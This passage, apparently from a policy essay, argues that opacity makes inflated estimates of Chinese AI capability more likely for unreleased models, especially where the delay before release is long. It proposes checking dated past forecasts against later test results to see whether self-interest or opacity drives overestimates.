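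### Where the argument holds

Opacity makes threat inflation more likely for unreleased models and secret government projects, where outsiders have no access and even evaluators with full access would struggle to agree on a measurement. The belief that a lead would be decisive adds to this risk when officials consider the harm from losing a race but ignore the dangers of racing. The argument mostly fails for released models. People can still exaggerate what these models do, but unlike with Soviet missiles, others can test them within days.

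The room for inflation therefore depends heavily on the delay between building a model and releasing it. If Chinese companies' internal models were only a few weeks ahead of their public ones, tests of released models would measure most of China's commercial capability, leaving little room for inflation. A delay of a year would leave much more. The discovery of a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would also strengthen the case for worst-case planning, because it would show that the ceiling was less reliable than it seemed.

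A record of past forecasts would be the best test of whether opacity inflates estimates. Researchers could collect dated public claims about then-unreleased Chinese models, note what each forecaster stood to gain, and compare the claims with later test results. If overestimates and underestimates were balanced, opacity would be making estimates less accurate without inflating them. If the overestimates came mainly from people who wanted money or lighter regulation, self-interest would be the more likely cause. If forecasters with nothing to gain also overestimated, and did so most for the capabilities they could observe least, that would be good evidence that opacity itself inflates estimates.
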